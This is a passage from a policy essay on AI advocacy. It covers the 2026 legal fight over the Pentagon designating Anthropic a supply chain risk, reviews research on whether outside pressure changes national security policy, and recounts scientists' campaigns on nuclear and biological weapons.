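On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect sensitive military computer systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it considers essential. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was vital to it. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

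The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred everyone who does business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

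Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She struck down the designation under the older law, which covers sabotage and subversion by an adversary, and barred agencies from carrying out the wider bans.

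Lin's order relied heavily on the department's documents. The department's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who now helps lead the task force overseeing the White House accord. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But two days later, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The department dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, after the company showed that it had no access to models once the department was running them.

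The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the department. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that a 2018 law covers the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. The judges accepted that the company's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

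Michael said he doubted whether Claude would keep working because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of it in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the department's broader position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to an essential supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

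Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceit and subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, while the California judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. This is roughly the position that the trade publication MeriTalk described after the first rulings in April, in which Anthropic can't work on Pentagon contracts, but other agencies can use Claude, and so can defence contractors in their non-Pentagon work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on 20 November, Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed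 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts examined different laws and partly different actions, so their rulings don't directly contradict each other. For advocates who try to persuade companies to adopt limits, the appeals ruling may be more worrying. If Lin is right, officials broke the law and a court can stop them. But the department can lawfully treat a supplier's safety limit as a security risk if the appeals court is right, so advocates could persuade a company to adopt a limit and then see it heavily penalized for keeping its word.

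The punishment was also less complete than the announcements suggested. Anthropic had feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the measures. But Lin suspended the bans within four weeks, and by mid-April the White House was discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company. The retaliation did not silence Amodei, who called for an industry slowdown in September and signed the accord with Trump four days after losing in the appeals court.

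The refusal also shows that a rival can supply what one company won't. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so Anthropic's stand did not keep frontier AI out of the department. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

### Why advocates face a different danger

The government punished Anthropic partly by using its power as a customer. Advocates usually sell it nothing, so it can't remove them from a supply chain. It would have to use other means, such as tax inquiries, subpoenas or visa decisions, where the law gives it less freedom. American courts allow the government more control over the speech of its employees and contractors than over that of ordinary citizens. Lin treated the measures against Anthropic as too broad to be ordinary contracting decisions, but thought the company would win even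 under the test more lenient to the government.

An advocate with no contract also avoids the argument that won in the appeals court, where the judges could say that the department was reacting to Anthropic's refusal to sign. Officials would find that harder to claim if they punished a group that had only published reports and organised protests, but they might still try. When Lin asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

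Small groups are much more exposed in practice than Anthropic, which could pay for two lawsuits at once and had a product that parts of the government badly wanted. By the main round of written arguments in Washington, outsiders had filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic and one, by Thayer, supporting the department, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic still lost that round, although its supporters included civil liberties groups, former military leaders, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google.

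Four weeks without protection did not threaten Anthropic's survival, but a small charity might lose its donors or its bank account in that time and never recover, even if a judge later ruled in its favour. The charity might also not learn what officials held against it. Even Anthropic, which held a top-secret security clearance, saw the department's detailed reasons only after it sued.

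## Who influences national security policy?

To use the leverage formula, an advocate needs a realistic estimate of the chance that outside pressure causes a decision. Some political scientists compare what groups wanted with what the government then did, across hundreds or thousands of proposals. These comparisons include foreign policy, but it is hard to tell from them whether a group persuaded the government or merely agreed with it. Other researchers run experiments in which they randomly choose which officials hear from advocates. This largely solves that problem, but the best-known experiments involve state legislators, congressional offices and mayors, not the people who decide national security policy.

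### Business leaders, experts and the public

Most early research on American foreign policy looked at one possible influence at a time. *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (Jacobs and Page 2005) compared several. It used three decades of surveys of policymakers, the public and several kinds of elite to find whose preferences best predicted those of policymakers, both at the same time and after a delay.

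Internationally minded business leaders had the most influence, followed by experts. Labour had less, and the general public had considerably less still, except under particular conditions. This order broadly held for economic, military and diplomatic questions, with some variation between the House, the Senate and the executive branch. In a 2006 working paper, Page and Jacobs added that officials and the public had disagreed about many foreign policy questions for thirty years, and that the gaps were not tending to narrow.

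The experts ranked second, which is encouraging for advocates with technical knowledge. But Jacobs and Page warned that business may itself influence the experts, and many leading AI experts work for AI companies. Their study also explains what officials said they wanted, not what they did. The delay between surveys strengthens the case for influence a little, since a cause must come before its effect. But a foreign crisis might change business leaders' minds this year and officials' minds next year without either group persuading the other.

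*Corporate Political Power and US Foreign Policy, 1981-2002* (Luther-Davies, Doniec and colleagues, 2020) examined 295 proposed changes in foreign policy that pollsters had asked Americans about, and whether the government made each change within four years. It compared these outcomes with the views of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where business leaders, academics and current and former officials discuss foreign policy. When senior CFR figures strongly favoured a change, the odds that it happened were about 14 times as high as when they strongly opposed it. A change with a 20% chance under strong opposition would have about a 78% chance under strong support. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6 to 31 times. After accounting for the CFR's views, policy had no clear link to the positions of business lobbies or mass-membership groups.

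The CFR's view prevailed on about 70% of the questions. Most of the 42 questions on Central America concerned American efforts against left-wing forces in El Salvador and Nicaragua. Neither average nor affluent Americans gave those policies much support, but the CFR's view still prevailed on about 60% of the Central America questions.

The CFR takes no official positions, so the researchers inferred them from the articles, speeches and testimony of its senior figures. They treated past government service as an important sign of seniority, and President Reagan appointed 31 CFR members when he took office. The CFR's views may therefore match policy partly because the same people wrote the articles and ran the departments. That would make the CFR less of an outside influence, but it wouldn't make it easier for outsiders to join the people who shape policy. Mass-membership groups also tried to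 influence foreign policy less often than other policy, taking positions on about 6% of the foreign policy questions and 10% of the rest.

### What 1,779 proposals show

Those 295 questions came from a larger collection assembled by the political scientist Martin Gilens. It contains 1,779 national survey questions about policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each change, Gilens estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile, who represented economic elites. He also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) used this collection to compare the influence of average citizens, economic elites and organised interest groups.

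Average citizens' support predicted policy fairly well on its own, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page also accounted for the affluent and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08. The coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The table shows their model's predictions when the views of average citizens, the affluent or interest groups change and the other two stay neutral.

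| Whose views change | From | To | Predicted chance that the policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | A tiny minority in favour | A large majority in favour | Stays near 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 20% in favour | 80% in favour | Rises from 18% to 45% |
| Interest groups | Five strongly against, none in favour | Strongly in favour | Rises from 16% to 47% |

Gilens and Page counted interest groups on a logarithmic scale, so the first group on a side matters more than the tenth. If "strongly in favour" means five groups, one powerful group supporting a policy that no other group has taken a side on is associated with about a six-percentage-point higher chance of adoption. That estimate is probably far too high for a small AI charity, because the study looked at organisations like the AARP, the huge lobby for older Americans. Still, the average mass-membership group seemed about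 as influential as the average business group. Business did better overall mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute.

The three influences together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page suggested that this might be because their measures were imprecise, they had left out other causes, or policymaking is erratic. The low figure is a reason not to treat the table as a guide to any single decision.

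### Agreement is not influence

Average and affluent Americans usually want the same policies. Across the survey questions, the correlation between the two groups' levels of support was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page adjusted for survey error. This similarity makes it very hard to separate the two groups' effects on policy, and most criticism of the study starts with this problem.

In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) built artificial data in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent. He then applied the original method, which estimated average citizens' influence as near zero more than 20% of the time. Gilens reran Bashir's code and found that Bashir had kept only about 5% of his artificial datasets, which happened to be ones where average citizens looked weak. Bashir had also weakened every effect by converting the outcomes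 to yes or no. Without those two steps, the misleading result appeared less than 1% of the time.

Gilens's reply seems to rebut the simulation, but Bashir also made a simpler point without it, which is that average citizens and the affluent got their way about equally often when they disagreed. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* that the rich won somewhat more often than the middle class, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The inequality they found came mostly from the middle class and the rich blocking policies that the poor wanted.

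The newest and most damaging criticism comes from Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. In earlier work, Gilens had tried to find out whom the government follows by looking only at policies where support among rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns showed that this restriction can create a false pattern known as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of two groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The following example uses four made-up policies to show how this happens.

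| Policy | Poor in favour | Affluent in favour | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The affluent support policies A and B more than the poor do, while the poor support C and D more than the affluent do. Within each pair, the policy with more support among the poor is more likely to be adopted. But across all four, the two policies that most of the poor support are no more likely to be adopted, on average, than the two that most of them oppose, so the poor appear to have almost no influence.

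One explanation is that the government follows the affluent and ignores the poor. Another is that it responds equally to both, but something else, such as a hostile industry or the cost of a new programme, makes the policies the poor prefer harder to pass. Both explanations fit the table perfectly. Enns found the same problem in the real data. Even after correcting for Simpson's paradox, he couldn't tell whether policy followed the rich, the poor or both. He also found that the more complex model in the 2014 article depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of survey error.

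When Enns then treated the public as a single group, public opinion and interest groups predicted policy about equally well, with coefficients of 2.95 and 2.66 and standard errors of about 0.4. He could not be sure that this model is right either, but its results don't support the idea that governments ignore voters.

These data also can't show much about the people with the most obvious access to AI policy. Enns pointed out that a family at the 90th percentile of income in 2022 might be two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The data don't separate out billionaires' preferences, so the research can't show how often someone like Zuckerberg gets his way.

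In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, a reply to an earlier critique by Enns, Gilens distinguished a group's influence over policy from its agreement with the results. People can get everything they want without having any influence if somebody powerful wants the same thing. A group can also change a decision substantially and still dislike the outcome. Advocates therefore have difficulty showing that a policy would have been different without their effort. A campaigner who had spent years asking for outside audits of AI companies could point to the White House accord as a success, but Zuckerberg drafted it and the companies had their own reasons to accept it.

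### The pull of the status quo

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed lobbying campaigns instead of poll questions. To avoid studying only well-known issues, they asked lobbyists which issue they had most recently taken to Congress (review in the APSA LSS Newsletter, 2010), which gave them 98 issues. According to the university magazine UNC Endeavors, the team interviewed more than 300 people, studied 20,000 lobbying reports and followed the issues for four years.

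About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that resources mattered so little largely because rich and poor organisations were usually on the same side.

Past victories probably also hide some of money's influence. When an industry spends heavily to defend a tax break it won long ago, success means that policy stays the same, so the spending appears to have no effect. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) offers a way to reconcile these results with those of Gilens and Page by proposing that the positions of a few entrenched groups matter while the total spending on each side cancels out.

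Policy changed in the other 40% of campaigns, but some of those changes would have happened without any lobbying, so 40% is closer to a ceiling on the average chance that a campaign caused a change. These campaigns also involved ordinary issues and professional lobbyists, so an AI advocate who wants something drastic should expect worse odds. However, Baumgartner and colleagues found that when policy did change, it tended to change a lot.

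Gilens and Page found the same resistance to change. When 80% of the public favoured a new policy, it was adopted only 43% of the time. Even when interest groups and the affluent both strongly favoured a change, it happened just 56% of the time. A proposal can fail in committee, in either chamber of Congress or by presidential veto. Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one interest group took a side, the groups involved were mostly opposed to 55% and mostly in favour of 36%.

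It is therefore much easier to stop a law than to pass one, and for AI this mostly favours the developers. Companies may train more capable models unless somebody forbids it, so the work continues if Congress does nothing. An advocate who wants a binding limit has to get it past every obstacle. The advantage shifts to advocates who oppose a centralised project if the government wants Congress to pay for it, because they only need to block the funding at one point.

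Executive action is less subject to this pull. Neither the November chip rule nor the White House accord needed a vote in Congress. A president can adopt an advocate's idea much faster than Congress can, but the next president can drop it just as quickly.

### What happens when researchers randomise

In a field experiment, researchers choose at random which officials receive a message and compare them with those who don't. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, so a large enough difference between them afterwards is probably due to the message.

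In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan found that emails to state legislators in New Hampshire substantially increased votes for a smoke-free workplace bill. Groups that supported the bill had arranged for the emails to go to randomly chosen legislators. In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole estimated that phone calls from constituents made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill.

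By contrast, *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures, none of which produced a detectable effect. One possible reason for the difference is that constituents, unlike lobbyists, can vote a legislator out of office. The subject of the bill may matter too, since legislators are more likely to have a firm position on a well-known dispute than on a minor proposal.

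Chance could also account for some of the disagreement. Suppose 150 legislators are evenly split on a bill and a lobbyist contacts half of them. Even if the lobbying has no effect, the contacted and uncontacted halves will differ in their support by ten percentage points or more about one time in five. The 95% margin of error is about 16 points. An experiment of that size could easily miss an effect as large as the one in Michigan, or find one where none exists. Four null results together make a large and reliable effect of lobbying less likely, but a modest effect is still possible.

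Joshua Kalla and David Broockman measured access instead of votes in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a chemicals bill. All the prospective attendees were political donors, but the group mentioned this only to a random set of offices and told the rest that they were constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff attended in 12.5% of cases when the office knew about the donations and in 2.4% when it didn't. These percentages represent only about eight and three offices, so the exact ratio is very uncertain.

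That experiment didn't measure whether the meetings changed any votes, so it is evidence about access rather than influence. But it fits a point in the Cato Institute's review of Baumgartner and colleagues that money guarantees a chance to compete but not victory. AI campaigners who donate nothing may never get far enough for their arguments to matter.

The most encouraging result comes from Brazil, where Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with 2,150 municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy research, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. In a separate experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities about ten percentage points more likely to send such letters.

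A reminder letter is cheap, legal and within a mayor's power, and researchers had already tested it. Few proposals for handling an intelligence explosion have any of those advantages. The Brazilian result is most relevant to modest requests, such as asking an agency to adopt a better test for dangerous capabilities. It gives much less reason to expect a briefing to persuade a president to halt a national project.

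*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) tested messages about AI policy on more than 7,000 American state legislators. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email the legislators, sending some a story about AI and others expert information. Stories worked about as well as expertise at getting legislators to open links or sign up for a webinar. This suggests that advocates without technical credentials can get attention, at least from state legislators. But voting against a powerful industry might be far riskier for a legislator than clicking a link.

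### When a few officials decide in secret

The findings about experts and access probably carry over best to secret decisions. Officials who can't discuss a plan in public still need technical advice, and they are likely to take it from people they already know and trust. The CFR results fit this, whether its members influenced policy from outside or made it after joining the government. An advocate may have more influence by becoming someone a deputy national security adviser calls for advice than by organising a mass email campaign.

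Constituent pressure works less well on national security officials than on legislators. Legislators respond to it because they want votes and have a public decision to make. An appointed official may never face an election, and constituents won't know about a secret plan. Voters can still punish the president later if the plan comes to light.

High stakes could reduce or increase outsiders' influence. Officials facing a decision about national survival have intelligence agencies and their own scientists, so an outsider's report may add little. But nobody has managed an intelligence explosion before, so officials may have no settled opinion to defend, and their scientists may know less about frontier AI than some outsiders do.

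The 1,779 policy questions can't settle this, because pollsters could only ask about proposals they knew of. The data therefore exclude secret programmes and all decisions that officials made before the public heard there was a choice. None of these studies measured how often outsiders change a classified decision, whether officials who accept a safety argument in calm times still accept it in a crisis, or how much any successful campaign reduced the risk of catastrophe.

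Better experiments would not close most of these gaps. Suppose researchers could brief six randomly chosen officials out of the twelve responsible for a national AI project, and the twelve never spoke to one another. If opinion were evenly split, the margin of error on the briefing's estimated effect would be about plus or minus 57 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only a very large effect. Evidence about such small groups has to come from records of what they read, whom they met and what they argued about, and governments often keep those records secret for decades.

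## Did outsiders change nuclear and biological weapons policy?

Governments have opened many old records on nuclear and biological weapons, so historians can often see who read a warning and how they responded. Those who gave the warnings faced much the same problem as people who worry about an intelligence explosion, because they were trying to restrain a state that wanted a technology for its power. Many of them worked for the bomb project or advised the government, so they started with better access than most AI campaigners have.

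### Two appeals in 1945

In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory urged the government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. In *The "Franck Report"* (1945), they proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, watched by representatives of the United Nations. They thought a surprise attack would make other countries distrust any later American offer to abolish the weapon, and that an arms race would begin as soon as the world knew the bomb worked. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

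Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the authors had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

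Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb project and had worked on Franck's report, then tried to reach President Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

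On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. The petition's route through the army rules out any influence on the declaration, but anyone who knew only about the two documents might conclude that Szilard's petition had partly succeeded. Modern campaigners rarely have such a complete record of who read what, so they can easily make this mistake about their own successes.

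Groves's obstruction is only part of the reason the scientists failed. On 1 June, before Franck's group finished writing, the committee advising Stimson recommended using the bomb without warning. Four leading physicists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, then considered a demonstration and rejected it, writing in the Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The argument reached people with influence but didn't persuade them, at a time when the government had a weapon nearly ready and was trying to end a war.

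Groves was already looking for evidence against Szilard on 4 July, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*. The army's files also contain lists that sort the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the dates they left the project. Gene Dannen, who put the petition online, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Few signers went on working in the weapons industry, though some stayed away for moral reasons.

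### The committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb

In 1949 the scientists had excellent access to policymakers. After the first Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. All eight members who attended the October meeting opposed the effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response, and thought the United States could probably detect another country's test without inspectors.

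The committee's members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. But they argued that the weapon would be useful mainly for killing civilians in vast numbers, and that America's existing atomic bombs could already deter or answer a Soviet attack.

Truman approved the hydrogen bomb project on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) calls the decision "virtually inevitable" because of Truman's inclinations, his worries about Congress and the public, and his respect for Secretary of State Dean Acheson's analysis. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73% supported building the bomb and 18% opposed it.

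Many of the bomb's opponents blamed secrecy for their defeat. They had argued mostly behind closed doors, and after the decision the commission barred its employees and consultants from discussing even the unclassified science of the weapon. Polls partly support this explanation. In January about half of Americans wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union before going ahead, and by March 68% did. But on 10 March, soon after news broke that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviets, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production. An open debate might have won the scientists some delay, but in March more than three-fifths of Americans expected an attempt at agreement to fail.

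Historians also disagree about whether the advice was good. Herbert York, a physicist who had run one of the two American weapons laboratories, concluded in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been "basically correct". He thought the United States could have waited, relying on its large stock of atomic bombs, and still caught up if the Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb first. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness and continued its own work. These views are compatible, since American restraint might have been safe for the United States without stopping the Soviet Union.

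### The scientists win an argument about control

Scientists had much more success in the autumn of 1945, when they argued about who should run atomic energy instead of whether to build weapons. The Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given control to a commission of soldiers and civilians and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its secrecy rules. Manhattan Project scientists wanted civilian control, less secrecy and an international body to govern the bomb. According to the science writer Daniel Garisto, their laboratories had agreed by the end of October to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

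Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. In December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, introduced a replacement that gave the scientists most of what they wanted in domestic policy. Truman signed a heavily amended version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. The act put a five-member civilian commission in charge of atomic energy.

The evidence that the scientists caused this change is unusually good. The army, the president and the best-known wartime science officials all supported the original bill, and its backers expected it to pass quickly. TIME's *The Atomic Age*, written during the dispute, described the House committee as "flooded with scientists' protests" when it began rewriting the bill, and support collapsed within weeks.

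The scientists still needed help from people with power. McMahon wanted an issue that would make his name, and Truman's budget director disliked giving so much authority to a commission the president could barely control. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and (with some misgivings) Oppenheimer found the original bill acceptable. Officials who had doubts would have had little reason to fight a popular army over a technical bill without the campaign, and the scientists needed those officials to introduce a different one.

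They also lost much of the argument about secrecy. In February 1946 Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein 2013) describes how the leak undercut the campaign against secrecy just as Congress worked on McMahon's bill. By April senators had added an official role for the military and a sweeping new category of secret information called "restricted data". The House added FBI checks and a possible death penalty for betraying such secrets.

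The new category could apply even to people who had never worked for the government. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who worked out much of how an atomic bomb works from published sources, to show that secrecy was futile. Before the act came into force, Groves made them drop the part on bomb design by threatening to send their publisher an official objection. The act then defined restricted data so broadly that many people thought it covered private research like theirs.

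Civilian control also changed the arms race much less than its supporters hoped. The civilian commission built the hydrogen bomb, and the United States had around 18,000 nuclear weapons by 1960. In the leverage formula's terms, the campaign had a good chance of causing the decision (p), but the decision removed only a small fraction of the danger (c).

International control would have removed more, but it failed. An official American report in 1946 proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. Scientists' organisations campaigned hard for the plan. The Soviet Union rejected the version the United States presented, which let America keep its bombs until the Soviets had proved they weren't building any. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes extracts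 from a study of these years, which found that drastic proposals can win wide support after a shock but can lose it quickly. Officials had seriously discussed giving up the bomb, but within about a year hardly any of them thought it possible.

### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands was far larger than its designers expected. Radioactive dust fell on nearby islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons over the following year. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists calling for a test ban. Volunteers in St. Louis collected children's milk teeth and showed that they contained rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that builds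 up in bone.

Most of these campaigners wanted governments to stop all nuclear tests, and many hoped this would slow the arms race. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused testing from late 1958 until the Soviets resumed in September 1961. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but allowed them underground.

Lawrence Wittner, who wrote *The Struggle Against the Bomb* (1993–2003), a three-volume history of the movement, found evidence of its influence in government files. In 1958, for example, when advisers wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons, President Eisenhower told them that world opinion was in some ways more powerful than hydrogen bombs in forcing the United States to follow certain policies. This is better evidence than a match between what campaigners wanted and what happened, because it gives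 the president's own reason at the time.

Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who co-founded the leading American anti-testing group, SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. By early 1963 their test-ban talks had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory. Khrushchev believed the Americans had hinted they would accept three a year. When they asked for eight, he felt they had made a fool of him in front of his colleagues. Kennedy asked Cousins to tell Khrushchev that it had been an honest misunderstanding.

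Cousins met Khrushchev in April and came back convinced that Kennedy had to make the next move. He urged Kennedy to give a speech offering the Soviets a fresh start. On 10 June Kennedy spoke at American University, announcing new talks in Moscow and promising not to resume tests in the atmosphere unless another country did so first. Negotiators agreed the treaty in less than two weeks that July. Cousins then helped organise a citizens' committee to win over the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

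Allen Pietrobon gives Cousins much of the credit in *The Role of Norman Cousins and Track II Diplomacy* (2016), and the sequence of events fits that view. But Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were also pressing Khrushchev for talks through official channels that spring, and Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before he heard the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev six months earlier, and both wanted to make it harder for China and other countries to build nuclear weapons. Cousins probably sped up an agreement or made failure less likely, but both leaders already had strong reasons to want an agreement.

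The fallout campaign more likely shaped the treaty than slowed the arms race. Removing underground tests from the ban made the dispute over inspections irrelevant, because each side could detect tests above ground from a distance. The treaty ended most of the visible harm from testing but let weapons designers keep testing underground. The American military chiefs made a vigorous underground programme a condition of their support, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Many supporters left the campaign once the fallout stopped.

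### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 working for the US government's arms control agency. On a visit to the army's biological weapons centre, he learned that germ weapons were attractive partly because they cost much less than nuclear ones. He thought this was a reason for the United States to avoid them. It already had nuclear weapons, so it would gain little from a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, and developing one could show weaker enemies how to do the same.

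Meselson and others collected about 5,000 scientists' signatures on a 1967 petition that asked President Johnson to review the policy. The petition had little effect. In 1969 President Nixon appointed Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, as his national security adviser. Meselson sent Kissinger papers on chemical and biological weapons while officials were reviewing the policy. On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons completely and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, after Meselson had sent the White House a paper on them.

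Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) gives several causes for Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, had asked for the policy review. Congress had become hostile after a nerve agent apparently drifted from an army test site in Utah in 1968 and killed thousands of sheep. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Nixon could answer them by giving up biological weapons instead. The military chiefs wanted to keep a biological programme, but Laird's civilian staff did not think it was worth defending.

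Meselson therefore can't take credit for the review, and Nixon might have given up germ weapons without him. His contribution was probably larger on details such as toxins, which officials disagreed about and few had considered for long. He also gave officials who doubted the programme a military argument for ending it. Field trials in the 1960s had suggested that germ weapons could kill people over huge areas, so nobody could dismiss them as useless, but Meselson's argument still worked because it was about who would benefit from them.

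Nixon's decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It banned the development and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme soon afterwards, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, an explanation that Meselson at first found plausible. After the Soviet Union fell, he led the team that proved the anthrax had come through the air from the plant.

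Advocates helped change American policy on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union used the resulting treaty as cover for its own programme. The American renunciation still ended one large programme and made germ weapons less respectable everywhere. But anyone estimating its effect on the total risk has to subtract whatever the Soviets gained from their rival having stopped.

### A million people ask for a freeze

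Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposed freeze was simple enough for town meetings to vote on. On 12 June 1982, perhaps a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to support it and call for disarmament. That November, voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states where they were on the ballot.

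The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The version that passed was much weaker than Forsberg's proposal because it would have let the freeze lapse if arms cuts did not follow. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate never passed the resolution, and President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984.

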